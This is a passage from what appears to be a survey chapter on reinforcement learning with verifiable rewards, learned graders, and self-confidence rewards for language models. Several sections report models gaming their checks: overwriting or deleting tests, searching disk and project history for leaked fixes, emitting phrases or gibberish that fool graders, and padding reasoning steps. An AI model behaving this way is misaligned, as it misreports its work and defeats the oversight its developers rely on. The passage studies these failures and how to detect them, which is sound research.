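The last stage added preference rewards to make the model more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek used them in only the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. An earlier DeepSeek model produced the helpfulness ratings by comparing pairs of answers, so human preferences entered only indirectly. During this stage, scores rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 1.7 on AIME. Most of the improvement in mathematics had come from training against the verifier, before any of the extra stages. The finished model scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and 9.3 lower on China's 2024 high-school olympiad (78.8 against 88.1).

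### Ring-Zero

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active at a time. They kept the two-part reward and groups of 16 attempts. After 3,600 steps, the model scored 89.1% on the 2024 AIME. A 104-billion-parameter model with the same training configuration had reached about 72% after 5,200 steps.

The team then took the shortest correct attempt at each problem, had the model cut redundant passages, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results. This raised the score on the 2026 AIME from 84.2% to 88.1%, and a second round of reinforcement learning raised it to 92.5%. GPT-5.5 scored highest in their comparison, at 98.3%.

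Tang and colleagues also measured pass@1024 during early training. It rose and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe a discovery phase, in which the model begins to solve problems it had not solved in 1,024 attempts, followed by a sharpening phase, in which it solves the same problems more reliably. This result comes from one model. Pass@1024 also levels off when a test has few unsolved problems left, so the plateau alone does not show that discovery had ended. Researchers still dispute whether such gains amount to new ability.

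Other results from the project cast doubt on response length as a sign of better reasoning. The model's answers kept growing even on easy problems that it already solved at the first try. In the 104-billion-parameter model, doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response but barely raised the reward. Tang and colleagues attribute the growth to their first-stage objective, which gave longer attempts larger updates, and they changed it in the second round. A loose version of the format reward also let the model append endless garbled text to its answers, which stopped only when the rule required a proper ending.

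### When the verifier is wrong

Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and 2% are right. The verifier accepts all 20 right attempts and 5% of the 980 wrong ones, which is 49. Wrong answers therefore receive 71% of the rewards. If the model were right half the time, the same verifier would give wrong answers less than 5% of the rewards. The same error rate matters most on hard problems, where developers most want the model to improve.

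Training can still succeed when 71% of rewards go to wrong answers. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 attempts and rewards all 20 correct ones, plus 49 wrong ones by mistake. The average reward is 0.069, so a correct attempt scores 0.931 above average, while wrong attempts score 0.019 below it on average. If the 49 errors are random, training reinforces 49 unrelated mistakes, and correct answers become more likely over many batches. If all 49 share a feature, such as an opening phrase that always fools the verifier, training reinforces that phrase more than twice as often as a correct solution.

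Researchers disagree about how serious verifier errors are. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some hold that this kind of training tolerates false accepts, while others hold that it amplifies them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that most of the conflict disappears once random errors are separated from errors the policy can learn to trigger. For example, randomly flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered one Qwen model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. However, a Llama model collapsed at 30%, so not every model tolerates random errors this well. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

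Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier for decimal arithmetic. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. The same happened when the verifier rejected right answers in one common format, because the model learned to avoid that format. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every attempt passed by about step 50, and learning stalled below the level reached with the perfect verifier.

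The most striking results came when the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% in this case, against 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that it could not run and made up the output, and its final accuracy was 0.6%. The initial rate of false accepts did not predict these outcomes, so a low error rate measured before training is only weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train with.

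### How often verifiers err

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that more than 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were right, but that the checkers rejected 14% of right answers on average and 22% on one harder dataset. Wrong rejections increased as the models giving the answers became stronger. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms and ran them through four common checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the checker. For one checker, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle.

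Answers such as matrices and piecewise functions are even harder to check with rules. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which a popular rule-based checker and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave different verdicts on whether two such answers were equivalent. Human labels matched o3's verdict in 94% of these cases.

A language model that compares an attempt with the stored answer is more flexible than a rule-based checker, but it tends to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, on MATH-500, one such verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Policies can also learn to produce outputs that these models wrongly accept. In one run in their review, 94% of outputs became only the phrase "Thought Process:".

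Huang and colleagues show that a more accurate verifier can be worse for training. They checked answers with rules first, then had a small language model recheck only the answers the rules rejected. This raised the average score on six math benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. Fine-tuning the small model to verify answers made it more accurate on a fixed test set, but when it was used in training, the training reward surged around iteration 450 while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted as correct. A verifier trained to give its verdict without first writing out reasoning stayed reliable throughout a similar run.

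Test suites have the opposite weakness to rule-based answer checkers. They can accept wrong programs, because they check only the cases someone thought to include. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker was able to pass the tests with a repair known to be wrong for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes. Weak tests do not always harm training, though. In another study, they raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on separate tests unchanged.

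Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof may settle a trivial question or a different one. An audit of five Lean benchmarks found many such faulty statements, including some that were impossible to prove.

### Gaming the tests

A model can pass tests without solving the task by changing or deleting them, by writing code that recognizes the test inputs, or by ending the program early with a signal of success. In *Countdown-Code*, by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), the model could overwrite the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Six models first imitated another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, and two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Cheating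 peaked at 80–90% of attempts. It also carried over to other programming problems. Up to 14% of one trained model's apparent successes on LeetCode exercises were cheats.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested current coding models for related behavior on 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, after removing every trace of the real fix and blocking the network. Nearly all the models still searched for the fix. They usually tried to solve the task honestly first, and when they got stuck they searched the project's history, then its internal storage, then the rest of the disk. Gui thinks the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiments observed the models only after training.

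In a subtler example, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (*LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, 2026) gave models logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but checked only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly. Models trained with verifiers often listed the trains one by one instead of stating a rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were not trained this way, did not.

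Developers should watch for several signs during training:

- The training reward rises while scores on hidden tests stay flat or fall. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating began as the true reward leveled off or dropped.
- The reward jumps suddenly, or many attempts converge on the same odd phrase.
- Attempts read or edit test files, or search outside the project.
- Solutions list particular inputs where the task calls for a general method.

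Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot in general tell which accepted answers are wrong from what they observe in ordinary training, so someone has to audit a sample by other means. Finding the verifier's errors before training takes less work, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends giving the verifier many faulty answers at that stage to see which ones pass. Developers can also keep the tests where the model cannot access them. In one case in Gupta and Joshi's review, making the environment more secure cut cheating by agents from 6.5% to 0.8% of tasks without reducing how often they succeeded honestly.

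### Choosing problems

A model learns most from problems it solves only some of the time. Tang and colleagues found that 67.6% of the math problems in their collection needed at most 4,000 tokens, and that training on too many of these wasted computation and stalled progress. They switched to harder problems after 2,800 steps. Starting with the hardest problems would not work either, because most groups of attempts at the same problem would contain no correct answer.

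The answer format matters too. If a model can solve 2% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it will guess right on about another 24.5% of the set, so about 92% of its rewards are for guesses. A model can also work backward from the options. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, o3's score fell from 69.1 to 62.9, and the score of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, fell from 69.3 to 55.6.

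Contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning began, can make almost any reward look effective. Gupta and Joshi recount an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The same model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. The gain largely vanished on the newer 2025 AIME. Researchers still dispute how much of the gain came from memorization, but anyone evaluating a method should use problems published after the base model's training data was collected and test more than one family of models.

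### Costs and limits

Most of the computation goes into generating attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts, many of them thousands of tokens long. Ring-Zero's training ran on 320 Nvidia H200 chips. In tests, the smaller model learned fastest per step with groups of 32 attempts, but fastest per hour with groups of 8.

Checking a short answer is fast, but checking a large program can be slow. Slow evaluations kept DeepSeek from applying much reinforcement learning to software engineering, and R1 improved little there. Someone must also supply the answers and tests. When contest sites did not publish their tests, DeepSeek had a model write candidate tests, then kept those that known-correct programs passed and known-wrong programs failed.

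Programs cannot check some kinds of reasoning. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs in ordinary language because it could not reliably check them, and no program can decide whether a legal argument is persuasive, a historical explanation is sound, or an experiment is worth running. A program that can check an answer may still be unable to check the explanation for it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks for which a program had both the correct decision and the correct reason for it. A verifier given only the final decision chose an unfaithful explanation over a faithful one 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

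## Rewards from graders that read steps, proofs and open-ended answers

A model can reach the right answer by a wrong argument, for instance when two mistakes cancel out, and a grader that checks only the answer will still reward it. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter math model. Many contained a faulty step, and the share was larger on harder problems. Proofs and essays have no final answer to check. Lean can check a proof if it is written formally, but most mathematical writing is in ordinary language.

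The alternative is to have a grader score the reasoning itself. A grader that scores every step is called a *process reward model*. Other graders read the whole answer and give it a single score.

### Human labels for each step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. One used only final answers, and the other used reasoning steps that people had written or labelled. The rates of wrong answers were similar, at 23.5% with answers only and 22.3% when the model imitated human solutions. The models differed more in how often they reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Among problems answered correctly, the best model trained directly on answers, without human solutions, made a faulty step in 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for a model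 trained with step labels.

Those percentages are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if two raters must both object, and rises to 22.8% if one objection is enough. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right or wrong made predictions that matched people's step labels more closely than its own training labels, so step labels were not strictly necessary. Reinforcement learning with this reward model cut the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%.

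Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to competition mathematics and collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their grader estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these to score the solution. One bad step therefore gives the whole solution a low score: nine steps at 0.98 and one at 0.2 give 0.17. Choosing from many solutions to each problem, the step-trained grader picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 problems, more than either a grader trained on final answers or a majority vote. On 234 newer exam questions, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for the majority vote.

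The two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions. The grader trained on step labels did better at every data size. However, the researchers never used the graders to train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing among existing solutions is an easier test for a grader than reinforcement learning, in which the model changes in whatever way raises its score.

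### Labels from continuations

Human step labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic procedure for problems with known answers:

1. Cut a solution off after the step to be labeled.
2. Have a model finish it 8 times from that point.
3. Count how many of the continuations reach the correct answer.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding each step by the change it makes in the estimated chance of success. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed from just before a step, but only 1 of 8 from just after it, the estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.125, so the step's reward is −0.625.

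*Math-Shepherd* labels a step using only what happens after it. Its "soft" label is the success rate, 0.125, but its "hard" label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so this damaging step would be marked correct. Zhang and colleagues found that stricter thresholds made the grader worse, probably because on a hard problem the model may have only a 10% chance of finishing even after a correct step. All 8 continuations would then fail 43% of the time, giving the correct step a hard label of 0, and a stricter threshold would reject it more often. A wrong step can also be marked correct if the model recovers from the mistake and still reaches the answer.

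Wang and colleagues used the resulting grader for reinforcement learning. Its step rewards raised Mistral-7B's score on the MATH benchmark from 28.6% to 33.0%, while a reward model that scored whole solutions raised it to 31.3%. They did not compare the grader with an ordinary answer checker, although one was available for every problem.

Zhang and colleagues trained graders on three kinds of labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The middle columns give results on Omni-MATH, the hardest of ProcessBench's four problem sets. The last column gives the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, averaged over all four sets.

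| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Flawed: error located | Sound: recognized | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter model's judgment | 860,000 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |

The grader trained on human labels did best, with less than a third of the data. When the graders instead had to pick the best of 8 solutions, judged by final answer, the order reversed, and all three did slightly worse than a majority vote. A grader can score well on that test by preferring right answers, even when the reasoning is bad.

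One training set kept only the solutions on which the continuations and the judging model agreed about where the error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but a grader trained on the rest did about as well as one trained on all the model's judgments. A grader trained this way with more data and 72 billion parameters scored 78.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that was only told to look for errors, scored 87.9.

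### Why DeepSeek gave up step scoring

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a policy learns to exploit a learned grader, and retraining the grader takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek found such graders useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its failure did not rule out the approach.

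Later work supports the worry about exploitation. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy that learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored well, without solving the problem. This happened because training added up the step scores. Five good steps at 0.9 total 4.5, while twenty idle steps at 0.6 total 12, so the policy can get more reward by writing more steps. The paper proposes valuing a solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps, which gives 0.9 and 0.6 in this example. Padding then adds no reward, though a step that wrongly scores high is still rewarded.

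Other projects try to get step scores without step labels. PRIME, described in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), derives them from final-answer labels and keeps updating the grader on the policy's new attempts. This avoids the separate retraining that DeepSeek complained about, but scores derived this way can be poor at locating errors, and two graders of this type scored only about 31 overall in Zhang and colleagues' test. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses only right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions, but it trains the grader by reinforcement learning and reports that the grader learns to check individual steps. *StepWiser* (2025) still uses step labels from continuations, but trains a grader that reasons in writing before it judges a step.

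Even a better grader is still a learned model, so *VeriGate* (2026) argues against using step scores as the main reward and gives priority to the answer check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) goes further and replaces the learned grader with programmatic checks on each step. This requires steps to have a declared form that a program can check, which ordinary prose lacks.

### Written criteria for whole answers

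For an essay or a legal opinion, grading the whole answer often makes more sense. A *rubric* is a list of written criteria for doing so. For a question about whether a tenant may withhold rent, the rubric might give 3 points for stating the right rule, 3 for applying it to the facts, 2 for answering the landlord's best objection and 1 for staying under 500 words. An answer that misapplies the rule but meets the other criteria gets 6 of 9 points, a reward of 0.67.

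A rubric replaces one broad judgment with several narrow ones, and people can see exactly what earns reward. But the policy gets no reward for anything the rubric leaves out, and a sentence that mentions the objection without answering it may still earn the 2 points.

Aggarwal and colleagues regard grading with rubrics as a special case of using a grader that works out its own criteria while reasoning. They trained a language model to grade, using judgments that a program could check, and then used its comparisons of several attempts at each problem as the reward. Policies trained this way did better in mathematics, physics and instruction following than those trained with preference reward models or rule-based checkers. Training the grader on attempts from the policy it would be grading helped. Such a grader produced better policies than GPT-OSS-120B did, a larger model that had only received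 grading instructions.

Criteria about style are especially easy to exploit, because a model can write "first" and "second" without any logic connecting the steps. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tested a formula that rewarded partly correct answers, fluent text, length, mathematical symbols and words that signal steps. The fluency score rose quickly during training, while correctness hardly improved. The trained model solved 28% of 100 grade-school problems, compared with 40% for a model rewarded mainly for exact answers. The 12-point gap could be partly chance, since there was only one run per reward and 100 test problems.

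### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning in November 2025, this time grading whole proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had an earlier model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

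The grader reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a mark. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its mark and an expert's, so if it gives a proof 1 and the expert gave it 0.5, its reward is 0.5. With this reward alone, the grader could score well by giving a flawed proof the right mark but inventing the errors. The team trained a second grader, using experts' ratings of the first grader's reports, to check that the listed errors exist and justify the mark. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating.

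The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the second grader, and training aimed to raise them, so the rise is weak evidence that the reports improved.

The prover starts as a copy of the trained grader. It writes a proof and then a review of that proof in the grader's format. If the format is right, the reward is

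$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,q$$

where $s$ is the grader's mark for the proof, $s'$ is the mark the prover gave itself, and $q$ is the quality of the review. Some possible outcomes are:

| Grader's mark | Prover's own mark | Review quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

An accurate review of a failed proof earns some reward, but repairing the proof earns far more. The review scores also give GRPO differences to learn from when every proof in a group fails. Without this training, the model tended to mark its own proofs as correct even when the separate grader easily found errors.

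As the prover improves, its errors become harder to find, so the grader needs new training data. Shao and colleagues generate many independent reports on each new proof and have the second grader check every report that claims an error. If the second grader confirms enough of the reports with the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If it confirms no errors, the proof gets 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are thrown away. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced all human labeling. Its marks agreed well with experts' in spot checks, though the team gives no agreement rate.

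The procedure works because repeated grading can make up for a weak grader. If each report has a 20% chance of catching a real error, 16 independent reports have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. But if the grader can't detect that kind of error, 16 reports are no better than one. The prover and both graders come from the same family of models, so they may miss the same kinds of error.

The best evidence that the method works comes from contest proofs marked by human experts. The model fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 of the grader's readings. These results relied on a large search at test time, which began with 64 proofs per problem and refined them for up to 16 rounds. Shao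 and colleagues did not train a comparable model without the grader, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the reward.

### Training a model to check its own answers

The reviews in DeepSeekMath-V2 raise the question of whether learning to check answers also makes a model better at solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models. The model answers math problems, an answer checker labels the attempts, and the model then judges whether each answer is right. In one version, the model is rewarded only for its judgments. Half of the answers it judges are correct, so giving the same verdict every time would be right only half the time.

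The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks after 1,000 training steps:

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained only to check | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

Training only to check did about as well as training to solve, and it produced shorter answers. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458. Learning to solve did not reliably improve checking. It lowered the 3B model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training to check raised it to 65.7%.

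The comparison probably makes self-checking look better than it is, because ordinary training seems to have achieved little, at least for the smallest model. With a majority vote over several answers, the 1.5B model scored 52.2 on MATH-500 before either kind of training, 54.2 after training to solve and 55.2 after training to check. The evidence for alternating between the two is somewhat stronger, since it beat ordinary training on average at all three sizes, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. However, alternating takes more computation, and the method still needs stored answers to label the attempts. It is unknown whether the benefit extends to large models or to subjects other than mathematics.

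### How good a grader has to be

Graders do worst on the cases where developers most need them, such as solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. On such solutions in ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues found that a public grader trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels located the error 13.9% of the time, compared with 58.1% for their own 72-billion-parameter grader. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, even models trained to check solutions judged only 62% to 70% of another model's solutions correctly. Comparing an answer with a stored one is much easier, so o3's 94% agreement with people on disputed answers is weak evidence of how well it would grade a proof.

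As with other verifiers, a grader's false accepts do more harm the less often the policy succeeds, so no single accuracy figure makes a grader safe to train on. If only 1% of the policy's proofs are sound, a grader that accepts 90% of the sound proofs and 0.9% of the flawed ones will accept about as many flawed proofs as sound ones.

Before training, developers should therefore have experts mark a sample of the policy's attempts and measure the grader's errors separately on sound and flawed work. The sample should include right answers with bad reasoning, and padded or confident answers that fail on substance. The grader should have to name a specific error, and a separate check should confirm that the error exists. As with preference ratings, experts need to keep marking new samples during training to show when the grader needs retraining. Where a stored answer exists, the answer check should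 override the grader when the two disagree.

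## Rewards from the model's own confidence or agreement

A verifier needs a stored answer or a set of tests, and a grader usually needs labels to learn from. When a problem has none of these, developers can take the reward from the model itself, either by checking whether its attempts agree or by measuring how confident it is in them. Both methods assume that the model is usually right when it is consistent or confident.

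### Two recipes

The best-known agreement method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. It trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers:

1. Sample 64 attempts at a question and extract the final answers.
2. Treat the most common answer as the correct one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every attempt with that answer and 0 to the rest.
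4. Update the policy with GRPO on 32 of the attempts, and hold a new vote the next time the question comes up.

As a formula, the reward for attempt $i$ with answer $a_i$ is

$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = \text{the most common of } a_1,\dots,a_N\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME raised its score on that exam from 12.9% to 40.2%, and training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 raised its score from 48.6% to 63.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Qwen model's score fell by 1.4 points.

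Confidence rewards don't require a final answer that a program can compare. One version rewards low entropy, averaged over the attempt's tokens:

$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token. It is 0.69 when the model gives two tokens equal probability, and 0.06 when it gives one 99% and the other 1%. An attempt therefore gets a higher reward when the model strongly favored one option at each token. Other versions reward the probability of the whole attempt, or "self-certainty", which measures how far each distribution is from giving every token in the vocabulary an equal probability.

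### When the majority is wrong

Suppose that 9 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, 5 give the right one, and 2 give other wrong answers. The mean reward from the vote is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.496. The table compares the resulting GRPO advantages with those from an answer checker:

| Answer | Attempts | Advantage from vote | Advantage from answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
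| Common wrong answer | 9 | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| Right answer | 5 | −1.13 | +1.48 |
| Other wrong answers | 2 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

The update makes the common error more probable and the right answer less probable, so the error is likely to win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and proposes outside tools to correct a popular wrong answer.

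Sampling more attempts only sometimes corrects a wrong majority vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong vote. If the model gives the right answer slightly more often than any other, but a small sample happens to favor a different one, more attempts will usually fix the vote. If the model gives a wrong answer most often, more attempts only make that answer more certain to win. Close votes are the most suspect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while moderately common answers could be either and were a major source of false rewards.

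The accuracy of the rewards can overstate how well majority voting works when the model's wrong answers vary. On the 2024 AIME, Zuo and colleagues found that the initial vote was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer checker would have given. When the vote was wrong, most of the model's other wrong answers differed from it and correctly received 0. Zuo and colleagues credit these "lucky hits" for TTRL's success on hard problems, but an update can favor a wrong answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose 3 of 16 attempts share a wrong answer, 1 is right, and the other 12 each give a different wrong answer. Twelve of the 16 rewards are correct, but the three attempts that agree have an advantage of +2.08, and the update makes the right answer less likely, along with the other 12. If the model later solves such a problem, it must be because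 of what it learned on other problems.

### Sharpening

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides rewards that need no human labels into two classes. Intrinsic rewards come from the model's confidence in one attempt or from agreement among several, including the votes that some self-play systems use. External rewards come from other sources, such as unlabeled text, where a model can earn reward by using reasoning to predict a document's next words, and tasks that are easier to check than to solve. Finding an integral is hard, for example, but a program can test a proposed answer numerically at a few points.

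Their central claim is that all intrinsic rewards *sharpen* the model, meaning that they concentrate probability on what it already preferred. For the majority vote, the argument uses the same solution to the KL-penalized objective as DPO, with its factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. The winning answer has $r = 1$ and the others have $r = 0$, so if the winner's probability is $p$, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

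In the example with 16 attempts, setting $\beta$ to 1 for illustration, the common wrong answer rises from 56% to 78%, 90% and 96% in three rounds, while the right answer falls from 31% to 16%, 7% and 3%. Real updates make only part of this change each round. He and colleagues prove that the winning answer's probability still approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its probability. The proof measures the KL penalty from the latest policy, so the penalty doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. A more general version of the argument covers confidence rewards.

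To observe sharpening directly, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with an entropy reward on one MATH-500 problem at a time. In 22 of 25 cases, the model became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. Training changed whether its answer was correct in only 3 cases.

Sharpening on one problem can nonetheless help with another. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where its most confident attempt was mostly wrong, it began to solve two problems it had not trained on. This may explain a result that seems to contradict the theory. After TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 68.1% on single attempts, although the original model's majority vote over 1,024 attempts had reached only 50.8%. He and colleagues give the test as AIME 2024, but the score matches the one Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier contest. They conclude that TTRL improves real ability, which is hard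 to establish with this model because its scores also rise when the rewards are random.

### Rise, then fall

In a longer test, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems. At first, rewarding agreement with the majority answer worked as well as or better than rewarding correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried five intrinsic rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

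They attribute the timing more to the model's prior knowledge than to engineering, but their results show that settings matter a great deal. Majority voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per problem, but lasted the whole first pass with 8. The smallest batches caused a collapse within 20 steps. No setting they tried prevented collapse.

The kind of failure depends on the reward:

- Majority voting and self-certainty decline gradually.
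- Rewarding the probability of the whole attempt makes answers too short. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.37 and a 1,000-token answer 0.00004.
- Entropy rewards lead to repetition, because the model can predict repeated text with near certainty.

The reward and the model's confidence both keep improving after accuracy starts to fall, so neither can be used to tell when accuracy has peaked. Developers who use these rewards should keep a small set of problems with known answers and stop training when accuracy on it declines.

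Small datasets were much safer. Over 600 steps, training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. TTRL on 40 contest problems was also stable, and it raised scores on a different contest. He and colleagues think that a model can become certain about a few dozen answers without changing much in general. After training on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. Scores on other contests improved even when they chose 32 problems on which the initial vote was almost always wrong. Those votes can hardly have taught the model the right answers, so something else about the training must have helped.

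### Collapse as a forecast

If a model's confidence is a good guide to correctness, voting should work for longer, and the model may also respond better to ordinary training with correct answers. He et al. propose measuring this with the *model collapse step*, the step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards agree with the true ones. By then, nearly every attempt earns a reward for a wrong answer.

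They tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, whose collapse steps ranged from 14 to 195 in the fastest version of the test. Models that collapsed later gained more on the 2024 AIME when trained with correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training.

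This could save developers money when choosing a base model, but the sample is only seven models from three families, and some of the correlation may reflect differences between families. According to He and colleagues, the test also needs no correct answers, but detecting the collapse as they define it requires comparing the voting rewards with the true ones. Developers without stored answers would have to detect it in some other way.

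For longer training, they favor external rewards. Their example is Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, and training on its verdicts worked much better than training on entropy. After about 200 steps, the policy began to exploit the checker, but the checks later became more accurate again. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. The reward is arguably not fully external, since the model still supplies the verdict, though a program could check the same arithmetic without error.

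### Random and wrong rewards

The random-reward experiment mentioned earlier was one of several that Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, with these rewards:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
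| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were majority votes known to be incorrect. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong rewards, and some got worse. In these experiments, TTRL also often failed outside the Qwen family, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains for Llama and Mistral models.

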